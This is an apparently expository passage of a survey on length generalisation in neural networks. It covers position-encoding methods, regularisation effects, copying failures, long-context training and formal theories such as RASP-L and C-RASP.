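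A model can still answer incorrectly when the angles are within the range it saw in training. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested position interpolation on an arithmetic task with Llama-2-7B, which was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, interpolation cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39. The paper warns that lower perplexity is not the same as successful reasoning over the longer input, and that perplexity can overstate long-context ability.

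Another option is to reuse a small set of angles. Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, did this in layers whose attention covers only a window of recent tokens. Their rotations repeat after one window, so longer texts use no new angles. They trained models on texts of 768 tokens and tested them on texts of 16,000. Perplexity stayed nearly constant, and passkey accuracy was 99 to 100 per cent, compared with 11 to 37 per cent for models with rescaled rotary encodings.

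Training with skipped position labels, known as PoSE, uses short texts to prepare a model for long distances between tokens. It cuts each text in two at a random point and moves the labels of the pieces apart. A text of six tokens might get the labels 3, 4, 5 and 14, 15, 16, so its first and last tokens appear to be 13 places apart instead of five. PoSE keeps ordinary distances within each piece, unlike the randomised positions of Ruoss and colleagues, which leave gaps throughout the text. Because the training texts are still short, PoSE does not train the model to find one relevant token among thousands of others, where attention tends to disperse.

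### Predictions that depend on a few words

Golowich and colleagues propose that length generalisation is possible when each prediction depends on a small number of earlier tokens, k, that does not grow with the length of the text. In their model of such tasks, the answer depends only on k tokens, and the others are random background. For example, suppose "the password is" appears early in a text, followed by a number, and appears again at the end. To predict the next token, a model needs only the two copies of the phrase and the number, which make seven tokens if each word is one token.

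Their theorem concerns an idealised form of attention that weights sets of k tokens instead of single tokens. It assumes that the relevant tokens lie within a fixed distance of one another (locality) and that the scores depend only on relative positions. The longest training length N must be at least four times this distance. If some function in the class has an error of at most δ at every length, the learned function's error at a longer length M is at most η(N)·η(M)·N·M²·δ. The factors η, which are never below 1, measure how much the likely locations of the relevant tokens change with length.

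If a perfect solution exists, δ is zero and so is the error at the greater length. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly. With N = 64 and M = 128, the bound is more than a million times δ, so it is useful only when δ is tiny. Golowich and colleagues did not try to find the best possible bound, but they show that length generalisation can fail if any of the main assumptions, including locality, is dropped.

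Ordinary text often violates locality, because a relevant name can be arbitrarily far away. Position coupling can remove the need for locality by giving distant but related tokens nearby labels. Golowich and colleagues suspect that skipped labels have a similar effect, because the model learns to handle a wider range of distances, but have not proved it.

They tested the role of sparsity with a version of parity in which markers identify the relevant bits. The networks used rotary encoding with skipped labels and trained on inputs of 20 to 50 tokens. Networks trained with at most eight relevant bits remained nearly perfect up to 500 tokens. But when inputs had more relevant bits than in training, accuracy fell rapidly even at the training lengths. Networks trained with up to 10 or 12 relevant bits were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but did worse on long inputs as the number of relevant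 bits grew.

A second experiment varied sparsity by having the network write the running parity after every bit, or only after every second, third or fourth bit. Skipping steps shortens the answer but makes each written result depend on more input bits. All four versions worked at the training lengths, but the version that wrote every step generalised best, even though its answers were the longest.

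### Letting the model predict position labels

In these experiments with written steps, Golowich and colleagues used predictive position coupling. The network predicts both the next token and that token's position label, and both become part of its next input. The labels can therefore depend on the content of the problem, unlike those in ordinary position coupling.

They also tried the method on variable assignment. Given a shuffled list such as b ← c, a ← b, c ← 7 and the starting variable a, the network has to follow the chain from a to b to c to 7. Each entry determines which one the network needs next, so a designer cannot fix the labels from the length alone. Networks with predicted labels and written steps generalised well to inputs up to three times the training length, for chains of two to five assignments. Removing either made the results much worse.

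The model no longer needs to be given the labels when it answers a question, but it still needs correct labels in training. For variable assignment, a program can generate them because it has access to the chain. Nobody has such labels for novels or news articles. Golowich and colleagues suggest that the method might extend to natural language, but they tested it only on artificial tasks.

Their experiment on ordinary text used skipped labels instead. They trained a language model on passages of 64 tokens, adding skipped labels only for the last 30 per cent of training because using them from the start worked poorly. When they gave the model 128 tokens of context instead of 64, its perplexity fell from 17.59 to 14.74. The same change lowered the perplexity of a model trained on 128 tokens from 17.62 to 14.49. The first model's perplexity therefore fell about nine-tenths as much as the second's,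 although it had never trained on passages longer than 64 tokens.

To see how many of the more distant tokens mattered, they removed each one in turn and picked the five whose removal most reduced the probability of the correct next token. These five tokens, together with the latest 64, gave roughly the same improvement as the full context. The pattern also appeared in the model trained on 128 tokens, and when they used one model to pick the tokens and the other to make the prediction. This suggests that dependence on only a few distant tokens is a property of the text and not just of one model.

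But the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the five tokens. A model predicting the next word doesn't have that answer, and choosing tokens this way may exaggerate how sparse the dependence is. The contexts were also very short, and a summary of a whole book may depend on far more than five distant words.

### Training too long on short texts

The amount and length of training text can affect extrapolation even when the architecture stays the same. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that recurrent language models generalised better after training on longer texts, and that larger models needed longer training texts. They also found that too much training on short texts could do harm. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on 1,024-token texts began to fail on longer ones, but only after training on more than 7.5 times the standard recommended amount of text for its size.

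They traced the failure to the beginning of the text. When they removed the first tokens of a long text, the failing models' predictions changed substantially, although words that far back should rarely matter. Every training text had started with an empty state, and the models had apparently become too dependent on the states that arise soon afterwards. To fix this, they continued training from other starting states for 100 steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training.

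Random noise helped the smallest of three Mamba-2 models slightly and did not help the other two. Noise with the same averages and spread as real final states greatly improved the two smaller models but did not fix the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Starting from the final state of an unrelated text worked for all three, up to 32,000 tokens. Continuing from the previous part of the same text worked about equally well. The models therefore needed practice with realistic states, but not necessarily with long texts. With 500 training steps, they generalised from 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

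The models also used distant information. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token passkey problems with realistic noise in the starting state, a 780-million-parameter model found every passkey in texts of 256,000 tokens. Copying improved less. Small models trained on strings of 50 to 100 symbols correctly copied 27 per cent of the symbols in strings of 300, and 47 per cent when training included states from other strings. A long arbitrary string takes up much more memory than a single passkey, and the models' state has a fixed size.

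### Weight decay and dropout

Transformers can also lose the ability to extrapolate as training continues. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained 400-million-parameter models on texts of 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones, mainly with RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, results on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, results peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak RULER score was 55 per cent higher, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its peak.

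The group compares this to overfitting, except that the model fits the training length too closely rather than individual examples. Weight decay usually reduces overfitting, so its harmful effect here is surprising. In Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments, weight decay made success on longer sums slightly more likely, so its effect may depend on the task.

Dropout reduced the problem, but the effect depended on where it was applied. Dropout sets a random share p of a vector's values to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. In the usual design, normalisation comes next and divides the vector by the typical size of its values. Dropout increases that size, so the average after normalisation is lower in training than in use. With p = 0.3, the difference can be about 16 per cent. Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this. Another version, VPAD, also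 corrects the spread of the values.

The group then took SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on texts of 4K tokens (K means 1,024). They limited its rotary layers to the latest 4K tokens, kept the layers that have no position encoding unchanged, and trained the model on another billion tokens in texts of the same length. The table shows percentage scores for finding a single hidden fact and for RULER as a whole.

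| Further training | Hidden fact, 8K | Hidden fact, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

The models could find one fact in texts 64 times the training length, but the broader test was already much harder at twice the training length. Dropout also lowered scores at the training length, although VPAD lowered them less than the other versions did. Dropout improved extrapolation in Mamba-2 models as well as in transformers. Zhou and colleagues had found that dropout severely harmed length generalisation on addition problems. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this harm to where dropout is usually placed.

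### Copying repetitive strings

Copying requires no knowledge or reasoning, so it tests only whether a model can find the right earlier token. A model can do this by position, for example by finding the 50th symbol of the input when it has to write the 50th symbol of the output. It can also match recent context, by searching the input for the last few symbols it wrote and copying whatever followed them. The second method fails when a string repeats itself. In 01101110, for example, 011 occurs twice, followed once by 0 and once by 1.

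Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50 per cent, even though the inputs were far shorter than the models' context limits. The models also made mistakes when converting lists of repetitive measurements into Python lists. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a model can fail to use text exactly even when the text fits easily in its context window.

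To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, the researchers built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipping some symbols at random. All three models did worse when more of the repetitions remained intact, which suggests that they relied at least partly on matching context. Small transformers trained on random strings had the same weakness. They copied other random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings in which one symbol was much more common.

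Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with a relative positional encoding cannot copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. A two-layer transformer with rotary encoding can represent a method that copies correctly up to a length that depends on the size of its parameters. Large models have many more layers, so the more likely obstacle is that training tends to produce a different method. C-RASP can be used to give a related explanation of why repetitive strings are hard to copy.

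### Which position patterns transfer

Copying by position is difficult because the distance to the right symbol grows with the length of the string. Ignoring separators, a model has to look back 20 places at each step to copy 20 symbols, and 40 places to copy 40. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, study this with a single attention head that uses only positions. They fit it to short inputs, then calculate how often its highest weight still falls on the right token at new positions in longer inputs.

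With rotary encoding, the share is 1 for finding the previous token and 0 for copying. Under a mild condition, they prove that a relative encoding transfers to longer inputs only if the required distance is the same at almost all new positions and the encoding can favour that distance over all others. ALiBi usually cannot do this, because its linear penalty is always smallest at one end of the available range. This fits Singh and colleagues' earlier finding that ALiBi failed when the target was two places back.

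The theory correctly distinguished successes from failures across 2,625 measurements of trained single-head models. It does not cover tasks such as addition and sorting, where the content of the tokens determines which ones matter. Content can also make a task solvable when positions alone are not enough. Matching recent context works at any distance if that context occurs only once, which may be why models can copy long passages of varied prose more easily than repetitive strings.

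Nevermann and Gros trained transformers to copy across distances of up to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 tokens. Wider ranges improved accuracy at distances not seen in training, but the improvement was less than proportional to the number of training distances.

Wen and colleagues instead change the positions so that the distance to the symbol being copied stays constant. Their encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row after every line break. If the input and the output each have their own line, the symbol to copy is always one row up, in the same column or a fixed number of columns away. One-layer networks trained on at most 100 symbols copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length, and 12-layer networks did so at up to 100 times that length.

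This resembles position coupling, but line breaks in the text supply the matching labels. The group also trained language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on copying. The models copied longer strings well and did about as well as rotary models on common-sense tests. The method largely loses its advantage when no line break separates the input from the output. A version that learns its own rows and columns still generalised in that case, though only in tests on copying.

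### When positions are the wrong clue

Relying on position can be a mistake in retrieval, unlike in copying. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a transformer on descriptions such as "red circle and green triangle", followed by a list that assigned an item to each shape. The model had to name the item that belonged to the red shape. Its accuracy was perfect with up to eight shapes, the most it saw in training, but averaged 37.2 per cent with more.

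The researchers found that the model identified shapes mainly by their place in the list, not by what they were. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, still with at most eight in each, before returning to a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 per cent, and it now relied mostly on the shapes themselves. This change is probably because position is a less reliable clue in pictures.

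Pictures also take up many tokens, so the model might have benefited from training on more positions. To check this, the group spread the shapes over a wider range of positions by inserting meaningless tokens into the text. This raised the text-only model's accuracy to 57.5 per cent, a smaller gain than the pictures had produced. Using both pictures and inserted tokens gave 83.6 per cent. A prior that strengthens matching by position would help with repetitive strings but could make a model more likely to use this shortcut, and ordinary text contains both kinds of task.

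### How long-context models are trained

Developers of long-context models mostly avoid the need to extrapolate. They train first on short texts, which takes less compute, and then on texts about as long as they want the model to support. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an extension from 4K to 64K tokens, using slower rotations and YaRN. A second stage at 64K restored skills in mathematics, code and reasoning that can decline during the first. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an extension from 8K to 128K, with YaRN only in the layers that attend to the whole text. Both models use rescaling in addition to training on longer texts.

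Some models are trained on texts of a million tokens, so their success at that length is not length generalisation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of the steps in the model's long-context stage used texts of 1,048,576 tokens. The rest used texts of 4,096 tokens to preserve performance on short inputs. Like priming in multiplication, this mixes short and long examples, but here most of the training in the final stage is at the target length.

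Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model in the same family, did extrapolate modestly. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that it was trained on texts of 512K tokens and did better than an earlier model when tested on texts of a million tokens. The family uses no rotary encoding because its recurrent Mamba layers already provide information about order.

Vasylenko and colleagues compared training on long texts with extrapolation, using a test in which the model learns a task from many examples in its input. The released SmolLM3 had continued training on 100 billion tokens, with texts of up to 64K tokens. It scored 78.2 at 64K but only 4.6 at 128K. With YaRN, it scored 83.3 at 128K and 57.4 at 512K. Another version, with VPAD and attention scores scaled for length, had only 1.5 billion tokens of further training, on texts of at most 8K. It scored 72.8 at 64K and 76.2 at 512K. The released model scored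 higher at 32K and 64K, while the VPAD version scored higher at 8K, 16K and 512K.

Long-context ability can also decline when later training uses shorter texts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes extending the Super model to a million tokens and then training it on software engineering at 256K tokens. After that stage, the model scored 33.5 on RULER at a million tokens, apparently because 256K was too short to maintain performance at four times that length. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised the score to 81.0.

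Even a model trained at the full length can be unreliable at some tasks that use long texts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model without position encodings that was trained directly on texts of 128K tokens. As the input grew from 8K to 128K tokens, its score for learning from examples rose from 59.2 to 81.7, while its score for exact retrieval fell from 95.9 to 14.0. More examples can make a task clearer even if the model misses some of them, but an exact answer may depend on a single distant token.

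## What the cases share and which theories explain them

The nine tasks differ in how much their designers could build in. The table gives one strong result for each task and a main cause of failure in the same or closely related experiments.

| Task | Built in | Training inputs | Larger inputs | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | One position label per column | Sums of up to 30 digits | Over 95% correct at 200 digits | Training sums too short for a 500-digit target |
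| Multiplication | Relative position encoding | 5-digit by 3-digit products, plus 50 long numbers | Almost 100% correct at 35 digits | Any length missing from training |
| Running totals | A state with a nonlinear update | Up to 60 inputs | At least 90% correct at 1,000 inputs | Small errors that add up in linear versions |
| Sorting | Two attention layers | Lists of 16 numbers | Almost perfect at 256 numbers in some runs | Runs of consecutive numbers |
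| Shortest paths | A minimum over neighbours | A few small graphs | Error of about 0.004 at 1,000 nodes | Unfamiliar numbers of neighbours, in breadth-first search |
| Mazes | A repeated layer that keeps receiving the maze | 9 × 9 mazes | 74% solved at 201 × 201 | Too many repetitions, if the layer receives the maze only once |
| Written steps | A grid to read and write on | Records of sums of up to 3 digits | Correct at 5,000 digits in some runs | Long carries, after some training schedules |
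| Commands | Relative position encoding and a repeated layer | Outputs of up to 26 actions | 100% correct at up to 48 actions | A phrase pattern missing from shorter training outputs |
| Ordinary text | Short attention windows in some layers | Texts of 4K tokens | One hidden fact found at 256K tokens | Broader tests, already at 8K tokens |

The results use different measures, so the table does not rank the tasks. In most of the successes, the network repeats a small operation that is the same at every size, and its design or input helps it find the data that operation uses. Shared labels do this for addition, and edges do it for shortest paths. Multiplication had no such help and worked only at lengths in the training set.

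Many of the failures also involve features that are rarer in small inputs than in large ones, such as consecutive numbers in a sorted list, nodes with many neighbours and long carries. A network can therefore handle these features badly with little effect on its training error. A useful theory would predict from the task whether training on small inputs is likely to produce a rule that works on large ones. The best-developed theories of this kind are about transformers.

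### Short programs as predictors

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposes that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short program can solve using only operations that suit a transformer. The programs are written in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language RASP, and have no loops. Each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program may compare two positions or move one place forwards or back, but may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

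The RASP-L conjecture sets three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for it, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the training inputs but fails on others. The third condition addresses the problem the parity example illustrated.

One of the test tasks was counting from one number to another, so that 2 and 5 give 2, 3, 4, 5. A program can look up the start and end numbers, then keep writing the next number until it reaches the end number. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, they did not generalise at all, presumably because a rule such as "stop after 50 numbers" then fits the data too.

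The researchers found short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols, and networks generalised on all four tasks. The researchers found no short programs for ordinary addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, the networks' accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

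The conjecture also predicted the effect of changing a task's format, which is stronger evidence than explaining known results. With index hints, reversed addition has a short program, much shorter than the one for addition in normal digit order. The researchers tested both on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Most networks that wrote reversed answers made no errors once the training sums exceeded 40 digits, but none generalised in normal order. Networks did generalise in normal order when the training set gave equal weight to carries of every length, as the third condition would suggest.

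A short program can compute parity if it writes out the running result, and most networks trained this way on more than 35 bits solved 50-bit strings. For finding the most common symbol, the researchers chose written steps that no short program can produce, and these made the results worse. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* extends the idea to tasks, such as parity and addition, that a network can solve by repeating a short program.

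The conjecture has two weaknesses. First, RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Second, a network may not learn a short program even when one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that large transformers with random initial parameters mix many computations together, so they may not learn a task easily even if a short program solves it.

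### Counting programs and majority voting

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* uses C-RASP to make the conjecture precise enough to prove. At each position, a C-RASP program can check the current symbol, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. It can also combine yes-or-no results with "and" and "not". The result at the last position is the program's answer.

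This program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

1. A(i) = the number of a's up to position i
2. B(i) = the number of b's up to position i
3. M(i) = "yes" if B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i), and "no" otherwise

For the string abbaa, it gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

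The same three lines work at every length. They also suit attention, which computes averages, such as the share of a's. There are more a's than b's whenever that share is above one half, at any length.

For parity, the meaning of a given share does change with length. C-RASP has no operation for finding a remainder. The result of a comparison such as "at least three 1s" changes only once as 1s accumulate, whereas parity changes with every 1. The researchers prove that no C-RASP program solves parity, even with certain kinds of position information. But C-RASP can express the zero-two-four rule, which needs only three fixed counts. A learner limited to C-RASP programs could therefore learn this incorrect rule from the short strings in the parity example, but it could not learn parity.

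If a string contains only a's, a program can tell whether its length is even by using position labels that alternate between odd and even. Parity also involves evenness, but it is harder because the 1s can be anywhere. Another simple rule outside C-RASP is that the last symbol other than e must be a b. To check this, a recurrent network only has to remember the latest symbol that isn't e, but transformers struggle to do this reliably.

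Copying is within C-RASP if no symbol repeats, because the network can then find the next symbol by looking up the last one it wrote. With repeated symbols, it has to keep track of its place. The researchers prove that C-RASP cannot do this. They show that when each half of an input has N symbols, at most a constant times log N bits of information can pass from the first half to the second. Checking whether two arbitrary binary strings of 1,000 symbols match can require 1,000 bits, while log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The constant does not depend on N, so the limit is too low for long enough strings. The same argument rules out adding numbers in the ordinary format.

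The researchers trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple string-recognition tasks with inputs of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 recognition tasks and proved that none exist for the other four. The networks generalised to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that had a program. If the program needed no position information, networks without position encodings also succeeded.

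This is a very good match, but it shows what transformers can learn rather than what they usually learn. For each task, the group tried different training settings until one worked well on inputs of up to 100 symbols. The theory covers only learned absolute position labels and networks without position encodings, not the coupled labels that worked well for addition.

### A guarantee without a training length

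The proof in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* uses an idealised learner that has the correct answer for every input of up to n/2 tokens. The learner picks a transformer with nearly the lowest complexity among all those that accept up to n tokens and reproduce those answers exactly. Complexity here depends on the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the parameters and the attention between distant positions.

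If a C-RASP program can solve the task, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens once n is large enough. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one fails on some input, so the training data rules it out once the training inputs are long enough. But the guarantee is asymptotic. The theorem gives no bound on the training length needed, which could be 50 tokens or a billion. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a similar asymptotic guarantee for C\*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP.

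### Length complexity and the bounds for simple cases

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study length complexity to find out how long the training inputs must be. The length complexity of a set of rules is the smallest n such that any two different rules in the set disagree on at least one string of n or fewer symbols. Only one rule in the set fits all strings of up to n symbols, while shorter strings would not be enough to tell some pair of rules apart.

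They prove that no learner can do better than one that always picks the simplest rule that fits the data. For machines with at most c states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify the rule. Parity needs two states, so a learner that prefers fewer states can identify it from strings of up to two symbols. The zero-two-four rule needs six states, so strings of up to ten symbols are enough.

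Chen and colleagues also give bounds on the training length needed for two restricted forms of C-RASP. In the one-layer form, the program accepts a string if a times the number of 1s is greater than b times the length plus d, where a, b and d are whole numbers. If none of these is larger than T, a training length proportional to T² is enough. For the two-layer form with K heads, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K.

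Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove bounds for idealised transformers by replacing each long input with a short one that produces nearly the same output. For a one-layer network that only averages its input, 600 zeros and 400 ones have the same effect as six zeros and four ones. Two networks that give the same outputs on all short inputs must therefore give nearly the same outputs on long ones. Wittig and colleagues' guarantee for graphs similarly relies on a small training example that resembles each large input.

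For one layer, the bound is the larger of two terms. The first is 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. With p = 10, this is 1,024 tokens if γ = 1 and more than a million if γ = 0.5. The second term grows with the size of the parameters and the vocabulary. It also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε quadruples this term. Izzo and colleagues note that the first term can overstate the length needed.

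Their experiments support the general pattern. In one task, the correct output was sin(ω·r), where r is the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s, divided by their total. Errors levelled off as test inputs got longer, at a lower value after training on longer inputs and at a higher value when ω was larger. A larger ω makes the output more sensitive to small changes in r. The group found similar results for two-layer networks that predicted the next symbol from what had followed the same context earlier.

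### Why C-RASP has no general bound

Yang and colleagues prove that, for C-RASP as a whole, no algorithm can take a limit on program size and calculate a training length that is long enough for every program within that limit. This is true even for programs of depth two, in which one count can depend on the results of another.

The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string only if the equation has a solution.

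They first break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z, and represent the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs. C-RASP can check addition directly, by comparing the number of z's with the numbers of x's and y's. For multiplication, the string has to follow a pattern. This string represents 2 × 3 = 6:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

It contains two x's, three y's and six z's, and the capital letters help the program check the pattern. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. These rules and checks on the order of the letters ensure that each block has as many z's as there are x's. The full program joins the strings for all the small equations and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

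The length complexity of C-RASP has no computable bound, because such a bound would let a computer solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. To decide whether an equation has a solution, the computer would compare the equation's C-RASP program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to the bound. Any string on which the two programs disagreed would give a solution. If they agreed on all of these strings, they would agree on every string, and the equation would have no solution. The result also applies to transformers with two or more layers if they do not round numbers inside attention.

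Transformers that round everything to a fixed precision do have a computable bound, which is exponential in the size of the network. They correspond to a fragment of C-RASP that can count only up to fixed thresholds. The bound is tight, meaning that some rules need strings of exponential length. For example, a program can express the rule "accept if there are at least 2²⁰ a's" in about 20 bits, but no string with fewer than 2²⁰ symbols distinguishes that rule from one that rejects everything.

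This is a worst-case result for a whole class of rules, and it does not imply that ordinary tasks need enormous training inputs. The earlier theorem still guarantees that some finite length is enough for each C-RASP task, and a one-layer learner can learn majority voting from quite short strings. The bounds of Chen and colleagues and of Izzo and colleagues still hold because they cover narrower classes. For example, Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs cannot check whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep, a task that general C-RASP programs of depth two can do.

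Yang and colleagues suggest that their results give one reason why transformers eventually fail on long inputs. This is possible, but the theorem does not identify which tasks are affected, and many failures in the table have more direct explanations. The theorem also concerns learners that must be right on every string, whereas most experiments measure average accuracy.

### Many short examples or a few long ones

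All the bounds so far assume that the learner has the answer to every short input. Henry and colleagues instead consider random samples, which lets them compare the number of examples, N, with the maximum example length, K. They study fixed-precision transformers without position encodings.

For any two such transformers, a simple machine can read a string and track whether their outputs differ. This machine never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most C times. With an alphabet of s symbols, each random symbol has at least a 1/s chance of moving the machine forward until it reaches a final state. Further symbols can't move it out of that state, so a string long enough to reach one also shows whether the two transformers differ on longer strings that begin with it.

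The chance of at least C moves in K symbols is no smaller than the binomial probability

a(K) = Σ (K choose j)·(1/s)ʲ·(1 − 1/s)ᴷ⁻ʲ, where the sum runs from j = C to K.

With high probability, the error at every length from K upwards is at most ρB/(N·a(K)). Here ρ is s/(s − 1), and B grows with the size of the networks and the confidence required. If K is less than C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee, however many examples there are.

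Suppose there are two symbols and C is 10, and that 1,000 examples would be enough if every string reached a final state. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Maximum length K | a(K) | Examples needed | Total symbols (N × K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024,000 | 10,240,000 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6,628 | 99,000 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1,700 | 34,000 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1,130 | 28,000 |
| 30 | 0.979 | 1,022 | 31,000 |
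| 40 | 0.9997 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. Most strings of length 20 are already informative, so doubling the length again saves relatively few examples and increases the total number of symbols. Longer examples are therefore worthwhile only up to a threshold, which Henry and colleagues put at roughly s × C, or 20 in this case. They also prove that for some tasks the error does depend on N and a(K) in this way.

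They tested the prediction with ordinary training on three kinds of task, using strings five times as long as those in training. In one, the network had to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. About one in 335,000 random 15-letter strings does, and on average it takes about 50 random letters for all 15 to appear. Very short strings therefore provide almost no "yes" examples.

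In all three kinds of task, longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed, and harder versions needed both longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained network had little effect. The results include only runs that reached perfect training accuracy.

The formula describes the pattern, but developers cannot yet use it to work out how many examples to collect, because its constants are far too large for networks of normal precision. It also does not explain priming in multiplication, where long examples helped only on inputs of the same length. Those networks used position encodings, which the theory leaves out.

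### Compressible strings and bounded parity

C-RASP seems to wrongly predict how transformers handle a bounded version of parity, which accepts strings with an even number of 1s up to a maximum of 2k. A C-RASP program exists for any fixed k, so transformers should generalise, but in experiments they fail even at moderate values such as k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the size of the program.

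With k = 50, their program has to list 51 permitted counts: 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100. The rule "more than 100 1s" needs only one comparison, with a number that takes seven bits to write. The number of training examples enough to guarantee success can grow exponentially with program size. For bounded parity it can therefore grow exponentially with k, but for the threshold rule it grows only as a power of k. The group's transformers were almost perfect on longer inputs for the threshold rule but not for bounded parity.

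The bound on the number of examples comes from compressing strings. For example, a string of 1,000 a's followed by a b can be written as a¹⁰⁰⁰b. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that if two programs differ, they differ on some string with a short description of this kind, where the description's length is at most polynomial in the size of the programs. This holds for C-RASP programs of depth one and for the fragment that matches fixed-precision transformers. There are only exponentially many short descriptions, so exponentially many examples are enough, whereas the previous bound was doubly exponential.

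This explanation of the failures is plausible but unproven. An exponential number of examples is always enough, but bounded parity might need fewer. The examples in the proof are also specially chosen, highly repetitive strings, which random sampling rarely produces.

### What the theories leave out

These theories explain little about the graph and maze networks in the table, which have different designs. Finding shortest paths is hard for plain transformers. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) uses a looser test that allows a little further training on larger problems. The number of extra examples can grow only with the logarithm of the size increase, so the test allows twice as many for going from 16 to 4,096 items as for going from 16 to 256.

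Transformers generalised to larger inputs on sorting and on finding short strings, but not on shortest paths, network flow or parsing with a grammar. Davidovich and Ringel prove that extremely wide transformers cannot generalise in this way on tasks whose computing time grows much faster than the cube of the input size, or the square under a further assumption. This fits the failure on parsing, but computing time alone does not explain the failure on shortest paths, which are within the limit.

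Most of these theories leave out the network's random initial parameters. Yet in Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, whether networks trained to sort generalised depended on their initial parameters, even though sorting has a one-line RASP-L program. One of the idealised learners in Henry and colleagues' proofs picks at random among all parameter settings that fit the data, so it favours solutions that many settings can produce. But this learner has no initial parameters, so it cannot explain why they affect generalisation.

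The theories also leave out how long training lasts. They assume that a learner immediately finds a rule that fits, but Vasylenko and colleagues' language models first got better at long texts and then worse as training continued, although the design and the length of training text stayed the same. A theory based only on the task, the possible rules and the data cannot distinguish an early version of a network from a later one.

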